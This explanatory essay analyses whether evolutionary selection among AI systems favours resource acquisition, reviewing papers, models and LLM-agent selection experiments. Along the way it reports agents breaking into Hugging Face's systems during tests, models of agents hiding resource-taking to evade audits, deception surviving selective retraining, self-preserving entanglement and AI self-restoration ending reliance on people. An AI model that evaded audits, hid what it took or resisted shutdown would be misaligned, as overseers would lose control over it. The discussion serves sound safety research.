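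In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) studied correlated traits within a reinforcement learning run, in which a model produces answers and each update makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. They treated the possible answers as a population and defined an answer's fitness as its probability after an update divided by its probability before. The Price equation follows from this setup.

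The first simulation had 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. Every answer had a hidden quality that determined its chance of a reward, and some answers had a trait that did not affect the reward. The trait spread if the better answers tended to have it and declined if the worse ones did.

They then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on arithmetic questions with four options. Each prompt included a hint, such as a remark that another person had suggested option D, but the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. Across versions of the experiment, the hints were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, and a control version had no hints. They trained three models per version for 100 updates. Each update used 16 new questions, with eight answers to each.

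Each model answered 512 other questions, each with two different wrong hints. The influence of hints was measured by how often changing the hint changed the answer to match. Models whose training hints had been right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint. In the other versions, including the control, the hints had almost no effect. The final change predicted by the Price equation was within 0.033 of the measured change, on a scale where 0 means that hints have no effect and 1 means that the model always copies them.

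Copying a hint that is right 90% of the time is itself a good way to earn the reward, even though the reward does not depend directly on hints, so following hints was not quite a passenger in this experiment. The simulation is a cleaner example because its trait and its rewards were connected only through the hidden quality.

Soubki and colleagues also tracked 15 internal features of a second model, Qwen3.5-2B-Base, while they trained it on mathematical word problems. At first they trained only the layers after the one where they measured the features, so a given answer always had the same features and the transmission term was zero. Over 20 updates, the predicted and measured changes correlated at 0.98.

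When they trained all the layers, the transmission term was no longer zero. For one feature that was initially associated with correct answers, selection over the first three updates raised the average level by about 0.10. But the same answers came to activate the feature less strongly, which lowered the average by about 0.15, so the feature declined in all three runs.

These results come from selection among the answers that one model might give, where each update was a generation and correct answers were rewarded. They don't show that any AI system outgrew another. Among deployed systems, the population consists of models or agents, and success means that people run more of them. A model that follows wrong hints might lose customers, in which case market selection would oppose a trait that selection in training had produced.

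At the level of the market, all selection inside a training run counts as part of transmission, because it changes a model between releases. For example, if five developers each trained their models on questions with fairly reliable hints, all five models could become more inclined to follow hints while their market shares stayed the same. Finding out whether the trait also helps a model spread would require comparing the growth of models with and without it.

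## Do AI systems that take more resources get copied more?

Microsoft set up Windows so that users couldn't remove Internet Explorer, and some websites worked only with that browser. People switched to Google Chrome anyway, because Internet Explorer was slow and insecure and failed on more and more websites. Microsoft retired it in 2022. Hendrycks uses the history of browsers as an example of evolution outside biology, but the example fits poorly with the idea that resources lead to copies, since the browser with the privileged position lost.

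The selection argument depends on a link between taking more resources and being copied more. The last three sections assumed that a lineage had an advantage, but it isn't obvious that acquiring resources gives it one.

### From taking resources to making copies

Lo and Zhao measure a lineage's size by the compute it uses, so by their definition a lineage that acquires more servers has already grown. But selection favours acquiring servers only if the extra servers lead to further growth in later generations.

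In the summer of 2026, OpenAI tested about 1,200 agents on cybersecurity tasks. About 700 of them took part in breaking into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, *Alignment by Socialization*, 2026). But unauthorized access to another company's servers enlarges a lineage only if someone or something uses it to run more copies. A break-in also gives the developer a reason to retrain the model, which would select against whatever trait led to the break-in.

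The resources that a system uses are often a cost to whoever copies it. Suppose a firm runs two assistants. Each copy of either one brings in the same revenue, and every month the firm spends each assistant's revenue on running that assistant. If one needs 20% less server time per copy, the same money pays for 25% more copies of it. That gives the more efficient assistant an *s* of 0.22, enough to take it from 1% of the population to 99% in about 41 months. The other assistant could grow faster only if it brought in enough extra revenue to cover its extra server time. It might do so by giving better answers, but a rival that gave equally good answers with less computing would then outgrow it.

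The balance for one generation is roughly

*s* ≈ kx − costs

where x is the extra resources that a system takes, as a fraction of what an ordinary system uses, and k is the fraction of those extra resources that goes into running more copies. The table compares two invented systems that take the same amount.

| | Assistant that a firm runs | Agent that rents its own servers |
|---|---|---|
| Extra resources (x) | 20% | 20% |
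| Fraction turned into copies (k) | 10% | 80% |
| Gain from extra copies | +0.02 | +0.16 |
| Effort of getting the resources | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Copies that operators find and delete | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Lost customers | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| Retaliation by rivals | 0 | −0.02 |
| Selection coefficient (*s*) | −0.04 | +0.05 |

The assistant's odds relative to its ordinary rivals halve about every 17 generations, while the agent's double about every 14. The assistant would keep pace with its rivals if it turned 30% of the extra resources into copies.

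Skill affects nearly every row of this table, so taking resources may pay for a skilful system and not for a clumsy one.

### Hendrycks on competition

Hendrycks gave the original argument that the balance will usually be positive. He imagines companies handing more and more decisions to AI agents because firms that refuse fall behind. One firm tells its agent never to break the law, and a less careful firm tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent can do everything the first can and more, so Hendrycks expects agents with weak limits to outperform the others and spread.

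However, extra options help only an agent that uses them well. Suppose each violation earns 5 credits and the fine for being caught is 60. The agent gains an average of 2 credits per violation if inspectors catch one in twenty, but loses an average of 1 if they catch one in ten. An agent with weak limits can therefore earn less than a strict one if it is caught often enough. Customers may also prefer the strict agent if they can find out which limits each agent has.

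Hendrycks also expects certain traits to arise separately in many AI lineages, as eyes did in different branches of life. These include being useful and merely seeming useful. He expects power-seeking to help an agent spread because an agent with more influence and resources is better at achieving its creator's goals, so more people will adopt it. Such an agent could also pressure its users to keep using it.

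His example of self-preservation compares an AI that is simple to switch off with one that a firm has woven into its daily operations. The firm is much more likely to switch off the first, so the entangled system tends to last longer, but buyers may see the problem coming. Suppose firms drop 20% of the simple systems and 10% of the entangled ones each year. If new sales add 25% to the simple systems and only 12% to the entangled ones, the simple systems grow by 5% a year and the entangled ones by 2%. The entangled systems grow faster only if buyers don't notice the entanglement or don't mind it.

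Hendrycks argues that competition already erodes safety, citing the change from programs such as Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, to deep learning. Engineers could inspect Deep Blue's rules, but they understand much less about how later systems work. This is good evidence that developers will give up transparency for performance, but weaker evidence about resource acquisition, because the newer systems replaced the older ones by performing better, not by taking resources.

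Some of the argument's force also comes from the word "selfish". Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish when it helps a system propagate, often at the expense of others, whatever the system intends. An AI that does a job well and puts a person out of work can be selfish in this sense. Under so broad a definition, selection almost certainly favours selfish systems, but it doesn't follow that they will take resources against anyone's wishes.

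### Domesticated AI

Boudry and Friederich accept Lewontin's conditions but regard them as a minimum. Following Godfrey-Smith, they treat Darwinian evolution as a matter of degree. The clearest cases involve small variations, inheritance from a few parents, and success that depends on an individual's own features. AI development is a less clear case because engineers make large changes with some idea of the effects, and companies borrow improvements from competitors, which mixes the lineages.

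They compare this competition to animal breeding. A breeder who lets only the gentlest tenth of each litter reproduce selects harshly but gets gentler dogs. In the same way, intense competition need not make AI products aggressive. Boudry adds in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that companies, regulators and consumers all want AI systems to be obedient and helpful, and that this pressure has made some systems annoyingly cautious and sycophantic.

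*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) agrees that selection would not give AI systems a desire for control. It identifies sycophancy as the danger instead, because a chatbot that confirms unhealthy beliefs can make them more extreme. This resembles Hendrycks's own prediction that selection will favour systems that only seem useful. People can select against a trait in AI systems only if they can recognise it and want less of it.

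*Alignment by Socialization* illustrates how a lineage's growth depends on what the selectors reward. In one example, the environment rewards completing a task in 80% of generations and good conduct in the other 20%. As in the earlier coin-tossing model, a lineage that always puts the task first dies out the first time the environment rewards conduct. But in a training environment that rewards only the task, the same lineage outgrows any lineage that sometimes puts conduct first.

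Domesticated systems can also end up with enormous resources. Boudry and Friederich note that humans and their livestock make up more than 96% of the total mass of mammals. Farmers gave cattle land and feed because the animals were useful. A docile AI system could likewise come to use most of the world's computing power because people kept buying servers for it. Its usefulness would cause its growth, and it would gain resources as a result of that growth.

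A breeder may also favour resource acquisition without intending to. A farmer who keeps the heaviest calves for breeding will probably end up with cattle that eat more. A trading firm that copies whichever agent earned the most will favour agents that obtain more data, credit and access, if those things raise profits. Boudry responds that any harm in such cases comes from human aims, such as profit, and not from blind evolution. That may settle who is to blame, but it does not stop the trait from spreading.

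### Can the breeders keep control?

Müller and colleagues think domestication offers less protection than Boudry and Friederich suppose. Their April 2026 paper in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) warns that breeder scenarios could turn into ecosystem scenarios. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives their main reason. Farmers bred animals for traits such as milk yield, which did not affect their control over which animals reproduced, but developers breed AI systems for intelligence, which could help a system deceive people and escape their control.

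Boudry objects that decades of selection have made chess computers far stronger than any grandmaster without making them harder to control. But a chess program can only choose a move, while an agent with a bank account, a login and the ability to write software can use its intelligence in many other ways. The chess example shows that intelligence alone doesn't cause a loss of control, but it is a poor guide to systems whose work requires access to resources.

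Müller and colleagues also point out that no single breeder is in charge. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, and hobbyists, competitors and criminals select for different things. Boudry replies that selection by many people is still breeding. Thousands of people produced medieval crop varieties without a central plan, and their different tastes made it less likely that one type would take over.

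Whether he is right depends on what the breeders' tastes have in common. Suppose that, relative to other agents, resource-taking agents grow by 4% per generation among half of all buyers and shrink by 2% among the other half. If agents circulate freely between the two groups, the resource-taking ones gain about 1% per generation overall, even though half the buyers select against them. If the groups keep separate stocks, resource-taking agents come to dominate in the first group and other agents in the second.

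In July 2026, PNAS published a short commentary by Boudry and a reply by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026). *Reply to Boudry* argues that breeding AI systems can go wrong even under human control, because people can only judge a complex system by its behaviour and may miss rare failures. For example, if a system seriously misbehaves in one task out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of finding nothing, yet the system would misbehave about 100 times in a million tasks after release.

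They add that deception could give AI systems leverage over people, and that AI systems have already copied themselves in tests (a later section covers the evidence on real reproduction). Finally, they appeal to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of certainty is no reason to delay cost-effective measures against a grave threat.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry answers that animal breeders also judged only by appearance and behaviour for thousands of years, without knowing about genes. He also thinks precaution can do harm by delaying useful technology, and blames it for needless deaths that resulted from rejecting nuclear power. But he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents into the wild.

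Boudry's main argument is that deception doesn't benefit a language model as it does a moth. A moth's false eyespots exist because they helped earlier moths survive, but he argues that a model gains nothing by writing something deceptive, because its future propagation doesn't depend on whether anyone believes it. In the earlier essay, however, he says that AI companies respond to deceptive behaviour by retraining their models. If a company retrains the models it catches deceiving and releases the ones it doesn't catch, propagation does depend on deceiving successfully. This selection may be weak and recent, as Boudry would stress, but it would provide the feedback that he says is missing.

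The same issue arises with any attempt to delete systems that take too much. According to the HUN-REN Centre's summary, imperfect control selects most strongly for traits that help systems escape it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose taking extra resources gives an agent 10% more copies, and an audit removes 20% of the agents that take them openly. The open takers have a growth factor of 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88, so they decline. Other agents hide what they take. Hiding reduces their number of copies by 3%, and the audit removes only 2% of them, so their growth factor is 1.1 × 0.97 × 0.98 ≈ 1.05, and they spread.

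In the example, human control of AI reproduction can be imperfect as long as audits improve as fast as hiding does, so it doesn't support the summary's conclusion that control has to be absolute. An audit that found 7% of the hidden takers would push their growth factor below 1, and they would decline too. Harsher punishment may not help, though. Lo and Zhao find that penalties favour genuine compliance only in a middle range. If penalties are too weak, it is better to ignore them, and if they are too strong, evasion or a mere appearance of compliance becomes worthwhile.

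Boudry accepts that if AI systems began to reproduce in the wild, attempts to destroy them would select for hardier ones. He expects a long arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has lasted for decades without a catastrophe. That record is reassuring about malware that people write, but few of those programs could find new weaknesses by themselves.

Much of this dispute is about how close we are to an ecosystem scenario, which neither side has a way to measure. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) proposes that regulators assess how capable a whole deployment is of evolving, not just the model at its centre. For resource acquisition, it would be useful to measure the fraction of new copies that exist because a person decided to run them.

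The livestock example gives some support to the claim in the title of Ramsey and Tao (2026), *Selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous*. Cattle don't try to take over rainforest, but farmers clear it for them. If firms copied an obedient AI system because it earned them money, its demand for electricity and land could grow in the same way.

### When helping people pays

Lo and Zhao use a model of humans and AI to test whether a lineage does best by putting all its resources into copying itself. In the model, a proportion f of instances give up part of their resources, say a fifth, to do something useful for people. The rest put everything into copying themselves.

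In a normal generation, helping only reduces the number of copies. But suppose that in one generation out of ten a shared shock, such as a hardware failure, hits every instance of a lineage, and that instances leave copies after a shock only if people restore them. People try to restore the helpful ones. They restore a helpful instance with a probability of q and a self-serving one with a probability of 1 − q. If q is 0.9, the growth rate of a lineage, leaving out terms that are the same for every lineage, is

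0.1 ln(0.1 + 0.8f) + 0.9 ln(1 − 0.2f)

The first term covers shocks. A lineage that never helps still gets a tenth of the possible restoration, because people make mistakes, and one that always helps gets nine tenths. The second term covers normal generations, when a lineage that always helps leaves 20% fewer copies than one that never helps. The growth rate is highest when f is about 0.39, so selection favours a lineage in which about 39% of instances help people.

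Now suppose that lineages can also restore themselves, with half the capacity that people have. This adds 0.5 inside the first logarithm.

| Instances that help | Growth rate without self-restoration | Growth rate with self-restoration at half the human capacity |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.230 | −0.051 |
| 39% | −0.162 | −0.082 |
| All | −0.211 | −0.167 |

Without self-restoration, the wholly self-serving lineage loses to the mixed one by about 0.07 per generation, even though it makes more copies nine times out of ten. With self-restoration, it wins by about 0.03. Self-restoration changes that lineage's dependence on people without changing either lineage's behaviour or making either better at planning.

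The general formula for the favoured proportion is

f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − q)/(2q − 1) − (1 − p)h/(2q − 1)

where p is the probability of a shock, c is the cost of helping, and h is the lineage's capacity to restore itself as a fraction of the human capacity. If the result is negative, selection favours no help at all. With the numbers above, f* is 0.5 − 0.11 − 1.125h, which reaches zero when h is about 0.34. People's judgement matters as much as dependence. Even if lineages can't restore themselves, selection favours no help once q falls below about 0.74.

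These figures assume that people do nothing for helpful systems in normal times, whereas customers do pay for useful work. In the model, if people have each instance they judge helpful produce 25% more copies than normal, the reward makes up for the disadvantage of helping, and selection favours lineages in which every instance helps. This is the domestication argument in numerical form. But if q is only 0.6, the necessary reward rises to 100%, because people mistakenly give so much of it to self-serving systems. The two sides of the PNAS exchange could be seen as disagreeing about the value of q.

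Lo and Zhao also examine how dependence on people could end. A lineage might put resources into its own recovery instead of helping people. In their example, a lineage that gives up a fifth of its resources to help people gains 0.8 of the human restoration capacity, a return of four to one. If spending the same resources on backups and spare servers brought a higher return, selection would switch completely from helping people to self-reliance. The switch is sudden because both protect against the same shocks, so selection favors whichever gives more protection for the same resources.

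Dependence can also fade without any investment, because people have a limited capacity to restore systems. Suppose each instance can restore itself at a tenth of the human capacity, which gives an f* of about 28%. If the AI population grows to 3.4 times its size while total human capacity stays the same, each instance gets less human help and f* falls to zero. The change is permanent only if the population can keep growing without human help. Otherwise, later shocks will shrink it and make human help valuable again.

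Humans can also fail to select helpful systems, because finding out which ones are helpful takes effort and everyone shares the benefits. A hospital that carefully audits its AI supplier makes the product safer even for hospitals that never pay for an audit. Lo and Zhao find that careful selectors disappear if the benefits are shared equally, but can persist if they keep some of the benefit for themselves and enough of them exist to begin with.

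Even when selection favours some help, people may not benefit overall. If a helpful instance does as much good as a self-serving one does harm, a population in which 39% of instances are helpful and 61% are self-serving is harmful on balance. The model also assumes that helping people always uses up resources that could have gone into making copies. But a commercial chatbot earns the money for more servers by helping people, so the model probably describes possible future systems better than present ones.

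### Advantages that shrink as they spread

A system that takes resources may do well mainly because most other systems don't take them. Citing the biologist John Maynard Smith, Hendrycks says that a population of pure altruists is unstable because the first selfish individuals can exploit all the rest. That doesn't mean the selfish individuals will take over completely.

The standard illustration is the Hawk–Dove game. Suppose AI agents meet in random pairs and compete for a block of server time worth 2 units. Two sharers split it. A grabber who meets a sharer takes all of it. When two grabbers meet, they fight until one wins the server time and the other suffers damage worth 4 units. Each grabber wins half of these fights, so it averages (2 − 4)/2 = −1 per fight.

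| | Against a grabber | Against a sharer |
|---|---|---|
| A grabber gets | −1 | 2 |
| A sharer gets | 0 | 1 |

If g is the fraction of grabbers in the population, a grabber gets 2 − 3g on average and a sharer gets 1 − g. When grabbers are rare, they get almost twice as much as sharers. The two payoffs are equal when g is one half. Above that point, grabbers do worse than sharers because they mostly meet each other, so their fraction of the population falls. When g is one half, every agent gets 0.5 units on average, half of what they would get if there were no grabbers.

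If each unit of payoff adds 1% to the number of copies an agent leaves, the selection coefficient *s* is about 0.01 × (1 − 2g). Someone who measured *s* while grabbers were rare would get nearly 0.01 and might predict that grabbers would grow from 1% of the population to 99% in about 920 generations. Grabbers would actually make up about 48% by then, and they would never pass 50%.

The share of grabbers settles at the value of the prize divided by the loss from a lost fight. If the loser of a fight lost only 2.5 units, grabbers would reach 80%, and if the loss were 2 or less, they would take over entirely. Retaliation therefore matters more than it looked in the first table of this section, because it can determine where grabbing stops as well as how fast it spreads. Sharers could also keep grabbers rarer by recognising them and refusing to deal with them, but this simple game doesn't allow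 that.

### Niches and defence

Separate markets can also stop one kind of system from taking over. Suppose there is room for 600 agents in online advertising and 400 in hospitals. Grabbers outcompete everything else in advertising, but hospitals audit their agents and remove any that take more access than they need. The grabbers' share then stops at 60%, however large their advantage in advertising. If advertising grows by 10% a year and hospitals don't grow, the grabbers' share will rise to about 80% after ten years, even though there will still be 400 hospital agents.

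Defence can protect slower growers even if everyone wants the same resources. But Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* discusses how competition can push the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen, and its main example is the spread of farming. Early farmers were worse nourished than hunter-gatherers and had more diseases. But farming produced more food from the same land, so farmers became more numerous and tended to win fights with hunter-gatherers over territory. In this case, more resources did lead to more people, who then took more land.

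Hunter-gatherers on remote islands escaped this competition for a long time. Before ships could reach the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean, farmers could not displace the people there, and some Andamanese still live by hunting and gathering. Assadi treats the sea as an extreme case of defensive advantage, in which a group can ignore its competitors without losing what it has.

With a similar advantage in AI, whoever controls a set of servers could keep others off them. Suppose a slow-growing lineage securely holds 1,000 of the world's 2,000 servers. If nobody builds more, it keeps its half forever, however fast its rivals could grow in open competition. If its rivals build another 8,000, its share drops to 10%, even though it has lost none of its servers. Defence preserves a group's share only when the total is fixed, but it may still preserve what the group cares about.

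Assadi identifies two ways besides strong defence to stop competition from deciding the future, a world government and strong coordination between separate powers. He argues that anyone who is very confident that humanity will choose its future must be very confident that at least one of the three will exist. Someone might think there is a 50% chance of no world government, a 50% chance that coordination fails if there is none, and a 50% chance that defence is weak if both are missing. The chance that all three are missing is then 12.5%, and if nothing else could stop competition, they must give competition at least a 12.5% chance of deciding the future.

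Many disadvantageous practices survive today despite competition. Assadi gives the example that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. He suggests that rapid technological change has weakened selection, because a practice that is advantageous at one level of technology has little time to spread before the technology changes. If progress eventually slowed, AI systems that gained a small advantage from taking resources would have much longer to spread.

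## What happened when language-model agents were put under selection?

Experiments on language-model agents can show selection within days, because the experimenters can make the advantages large. In the market experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues, a mediocre arithmetic service became excellent or nearly useless within 25 rounds, depending on how the market paid.

### Adaptation without planning

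All 20 agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from Anthropic, and differed only in their prompts. Each started with 1,000 units of currency. In each round, every agent got the same problem, such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936), and earned 100 units for submitting an answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for each token (a word or part of a word) they wrote.

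The experimenters removed any agent whose balance fell below zero. To replace it, they picked a parent at random from the five most profitable survivors and had the same model rewrite the parent's prompt with some variation. The neutral condition had no payments, and the experimenters removed and copied agents at random. The table gives averages over ten runs of each condition.

| | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Founding lineages left | Share of largest lineage |
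|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors fined | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 5.1 | 47% |
| Tokens charged | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.3 | 93% |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 6.7 | 32% |

The prompts came to include instructions such as "Double-check your calculations" when errors cost money and "Silence is mandatory" when tokens cost money. All the final agents descended from a single founder in eight of the ten runs where tokens cost money, but in none of the neutral runs.

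The token market had no rule about accuracy, but accuracy fell because selection favored short answers and the model is better at arithmetic when it writes out its working. Across all 1,751 prompts, the correlation between an agent's token use and its accuracy was 0.82. Real customers might have left a service that was wrong nine times out of ten. But in some kinds of work nobody checks the answers, and a useless agent that uses few tokens could spread there in the same way.

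The model that rewrote the prompts knew no more about the payments than the agents did. The populations adapted anyway, so selection among AI systems doesn't require systems that plan for their own survival. Selection in this experiment did rely on a good deal of other competence, though. Every agent submitted an answer in every round because the same capable model wrote its prompt and followed it, whereas random changes to an ordinary program would often have broken the program.

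### How strong was the selection?

At the start, an average agent in the first market could expect to lose 215 units per round (100 earned, minus a 63% chance of a 500-unit fine). In the second market it lost 209. In both markets, a typical founder went bankrupt in about the fifth round. To stay in business indefinitely, an agent had to get more than 80% of its answers right in the first market or write fewer than 100 tokens per answer in the second.

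Small differences in behaviour made large differences in survival. In the token market, an agent that wrote 309 tokens per answer lasted until the fifth round, and one that wrote 250 lasted until the seventh. One lineage grew from 5% of the population to 93% in 25 rounds, which would require a selection coefficient (*s*) of about 0.22 per round if the growth were steady. Part of that growth was luck, since the largest lineage in the neutral runs also grew to 32%, but the advantage was clearly far above 1%.

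This experiment's ten runs were too few to detect an advantage of 1%. With 20 agents, that advantage raises a single newcomer's chance of taking over only from 5% to 6% (see the section on drift).

The token market replaced about two agents per round, or roughly 50 in a run. The market that fined errors replaced only about 18, fewer than its whole population, so much of its improvement could have come from removing the worst founders and keeping the best rather than from better new prompts. *Inheritance as an Admission Test for LLM Prompt Merge Operators* (2026), which also studies populations of prompts on a single unchanging model, warns that elimination alone can raise a population's average. It therefore compares later prompts with the best prompt in the first generation. The averages Pilgrim and colleagues report don't show whether their later prompts beat the best founder.

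### Separating selection from rewriting

Accuracy rose from 38% to 67% in the neutral condition, where no agent had an advantage. The rise wasn't statistically significant after correction for the paper's twelve tests (p = 0.117, or 0.039 uncorrected). But ten runs may be too few to detect a real effect, and Pilgrim and colleagues don't rule out that the rewriting tends to make prompts more elaborate.

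If that tendency is real, it could explain about half of the improvement in the market that fined errors, where accuracy rose by 57 points compared with 29 in the neutral runs. In the token market, selection would have had to work against it. (Subtracting one figure from the other is only a rough guide, since the effect of rewriting may depend on the prompt.)

By the last round, accuracy in both markets differed significantly from accuracy in the neutral runs. Token use also differed significantly in the market where tokens cost money. Where tokens were free, agents used 443 tokens per answer, compared with 383 in the neutral runs, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

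Tokens were the only resource these agents could use more or less of. Token use fell by about half when agents had to pay for them, and selection didn't clearly favor using more when they were free. This fits the point in the last section that resources are often a cost to whoever copies a system. But it doesn't test resource acquisition, because no agent could turn extra tokens into extra copies.

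An earlier experiment shows why the neutral runs are useful. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had 12 agents play a game in which a player could give resources to a partner, who received twice the amount given. After 12 rounds, the richer half survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. This repeated for ten generations. Groups running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous and earned more, while groups running on GPT-4o became less trusting.

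Vallinder and Hughes told the agents that they should maximise their resources and that the best-performing half would survive. The greater generosity might have come from selection, from agents reasoning about the advice they had read, or from a general tendency of the model to write more cooperative strategies each time. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it had no neutral condition and the agents were fully informed.

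Even a neutral condition measures only the average bias of the copying process, not how faithfully an individual offspring inherits its parent's habits. *Inheritance as an Admission Test for LLM Prompt Merge Operators* tests inheritance more directly for methods that merge two prompts. It compares each merged prompt with one the same method produces without the second parent. If both differ from the original in the same way, the change is only drift from paraphrasing. Pilgrim and colleagues report no comparable measure for parents and offspring, although a few lineages could hardly have taken over because of their low token use unless their offspring inherited much of it.

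### A winner that played badly

Huynh and colleagues calculated which of five models would spread, without copying any agents. They used payoffs from the game described earlier, in which six players contribute to a shared pool. Qwen3-235B won in a population of six but lost to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite in a population of 30 at the higher risks.

Qwen won without planning well. It usually contributed its fair share for nine rounds and then nothing in the tenth. It skipped that last contribution 93% of the time, whether or not the group needed it. All-Qwen groups reached the target in only 2% of games. When the risk of losing everything was between 60% and 90%, they would have earned more by contributing nothing at all.

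None of the models played anything like an optimal policy. In each of 1,000 games, one model played with five scripted partners, so Huynh and colleagues could calculate the best play exactly. The models achieved it in 186 games, and in all of those the best play happened to be the fair share that most models contributed by default.

It is easiest to see why population size matters when the risk is 90%. When one Qwen agent sat with five Gemini agents, its missing payment often made the whole table fail, so it earned 9.52 units on average and they earned 9.16. Six Gemini agents earned 20 each. A population of six has only one table, so the Qwen agent is always slightly ahead of the others. Its chance of taking over is 26%, compared with 17% for a newcomer with no advantage.

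In a population of 30, most Gemini agents sit at other tables and still earn 20. The Gemini agents average about 18.1, almost twice what the Qwen agent earns. The Qwen agent's chance of taking over drops to about 4 in 10³¹, although it behaves the same way in both populations.

### What weak selection changed

The imitation rule in these calculations can be translated into a selection coefficient. Each agent compares its earnings with those of another agent that earns Δ more (or less, if Δ is negative), and copies it with a probability of

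1 / (1 + e^(−βΔ))

where β measures how strongly earnings affect the choice. If β is zero, agents copy each other half the time whatever they earn. Now suppose one version earns Δ more than another. The chance of copying the better version, minus the chance of copying the worse one, is tanh(βΔ/2). If each agent makes one comparison per generation, this difference is *s*. For small gaps it is close to βΔ/2.

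Huynh and colleagues mainly used a β of 1, at which the Qwen agent's lead of 0.36 units at the shared table gives an *s* of about 0.18. With a β of 0.1, *s* is only 0.018. In a population of six, N × *s* is then about 0.1, so the lead is effectively neutral.

The results with the weaker rule fit this. In the population of six, no model had more than 34% of the long-run weight, compared with the 20% each that would mean no selection. GPT-5.6 Luna narrowly replaced Qwen as the leader at moderate and high risk. In the population of 30, the winners stayed the same because the gaps were much larger. At a risk of 90%, a lone Qwen agent among 29 Gemini agents still had an *s* of about −0.4 under the weaker rule.

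The winner also depended on which other models were available. Luna won with six agents when the researchers removed Qwen from the calculation, and with 30 agents at moderate and high risk when they removed Gemini.

### Taking more from a shared resource

A third study comes closer to resource acquisition. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 512 users whose AI assistants played games in groups of four or 64. Each user had one of three models and one of two attitudes, Collective or Selfish. The models had written their strategies in advance, first in words and then as code, from prompts that explained the game and specified the attitude.

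In one game, the assistants harvested a shared resource that partly grew back after every round. Each could take a normal amount or double. The stock recovered completely if everyone took the normal amount, but was gone after one round if everyone took double.

Suppose one assistant takes twice as much from a full stock as each of the others, who restrain themselves. In a group of four, the next round's stock is about 16% smaller, which hurts the taker as well as everyone else. In a group of 64, it is less than 1% smaller, and the taker still gets twice as much as anyone else.

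After every generation, each user compared earnings with another user chosen at random and copied that user's model and attitude with the probability given above. The researchers set β to 1 and measured earnings on a scale from 0 to 1. The model and the attitude each had a 0.25% chance of changing at random in every generation. The researchers ran the simulation 100 times for each game and group size, with 2,000 generations per run. The next table gives the averages over the last 100 generations, with welfare measured on a scale from the worst to the best possible total in each game.

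| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying into a shared fund | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Harvesting a shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

There was no condition without selection, but Collective users would average 50% in one, because random changes favour neither attitude. In large groups, Selfish users became far more common than that in all three games. In groups of 64, Collective users made up between 23% and 36% with a β of 0.25, and between 3% and 6% with a β of 4.

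These figures allow a rough estimate of how strong the selection was. If x is the share of Collective users and μ is the chance that an attitude changes, random changes raise x by μ(1 − 2x) per generation. Selection for the Selfish attitude lowers it by *s*x(1 − x). The two balance when

*s* = μ(1 − 2x) / (x(1 − x))

For groups of 64, this gives an *s* of about 0.01 in the harvesting game and about 0.025 in the disaster game. The calculation is approximate because it ignores chance and assumes a constant advantage, but it suggests that an advantage of 1 to 2.5 per cent was enough to change a population of 512 completely. For harvesting in groups of four, the Collective attitude had an advantage of about 0.001, which is close to neutral at this population size.

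This is the best evidence from these experiments that a small advantage for taking more can matter. But Willis and colleagues assumed the most disputed step, that every user copies whoever earned more. They left out brand loyalty, the cost of switching and anything else users might care about. If operators had shut down assistants that took double, the result could have been the opposite.

Users also copied only another user's model and attitude, not the strategy itself. Each copier got a strategy drawn at random from the 512 that the model had written for that attitude. The copied combination of model and attitude survived the random changes 99.5% of the time, but an unusually clever strategy couldn't spread on its own.

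The name of an attitude can also be a poor guide to how its strategies behave. In the harvesting game with groups of four and a β of 4, only 12% of users were Collective, yet welfare reached 94%. Selfish strategies written by Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had taken over, and in small groups they harvested little enough to preserve the stock.

### Agents that made copies without inheriting differences

In the studies so far, agents couldn't use what they earned to make copies. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, let them do so. Their agents moved around a grid looking for energy. A step took 2 units, a source of energy provided 50, and making a copy took 150, so an agent needed three sources to make one copy, plus the energy to reach them. Agents that ran out of energy died.

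The prompt explained these rules but gave the agents no goal. When energy was plentiful, they reproduced anyway, and over 200 steps their number grew exponentially with very few deaths. Most made a copy almost as soon as they had enough energy, while others saved up much more first.

The experiment didn't test whether better foragers would take over, although this looks like a population in which they would. Masumori and Ikegami used only GPT-4o-mini in this run because of the cost of running a growing population, and all the agents started with identical prompts. They did not measure whether the offspring of early reproducers also reproduced early, or whether any line grew faster than another because of a trait it passed on. The experiment therefore shows foraging, copying and varied behaviour, but no inherited difference in growth.

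Other runs did find differences that offspring could have inherited. When two agents were about to run out of energy and none was left to find, GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared in 83%. Each offspring runs on its parent's model, so a mixed population could have shown which behavior spreads, but each population contained only one model.

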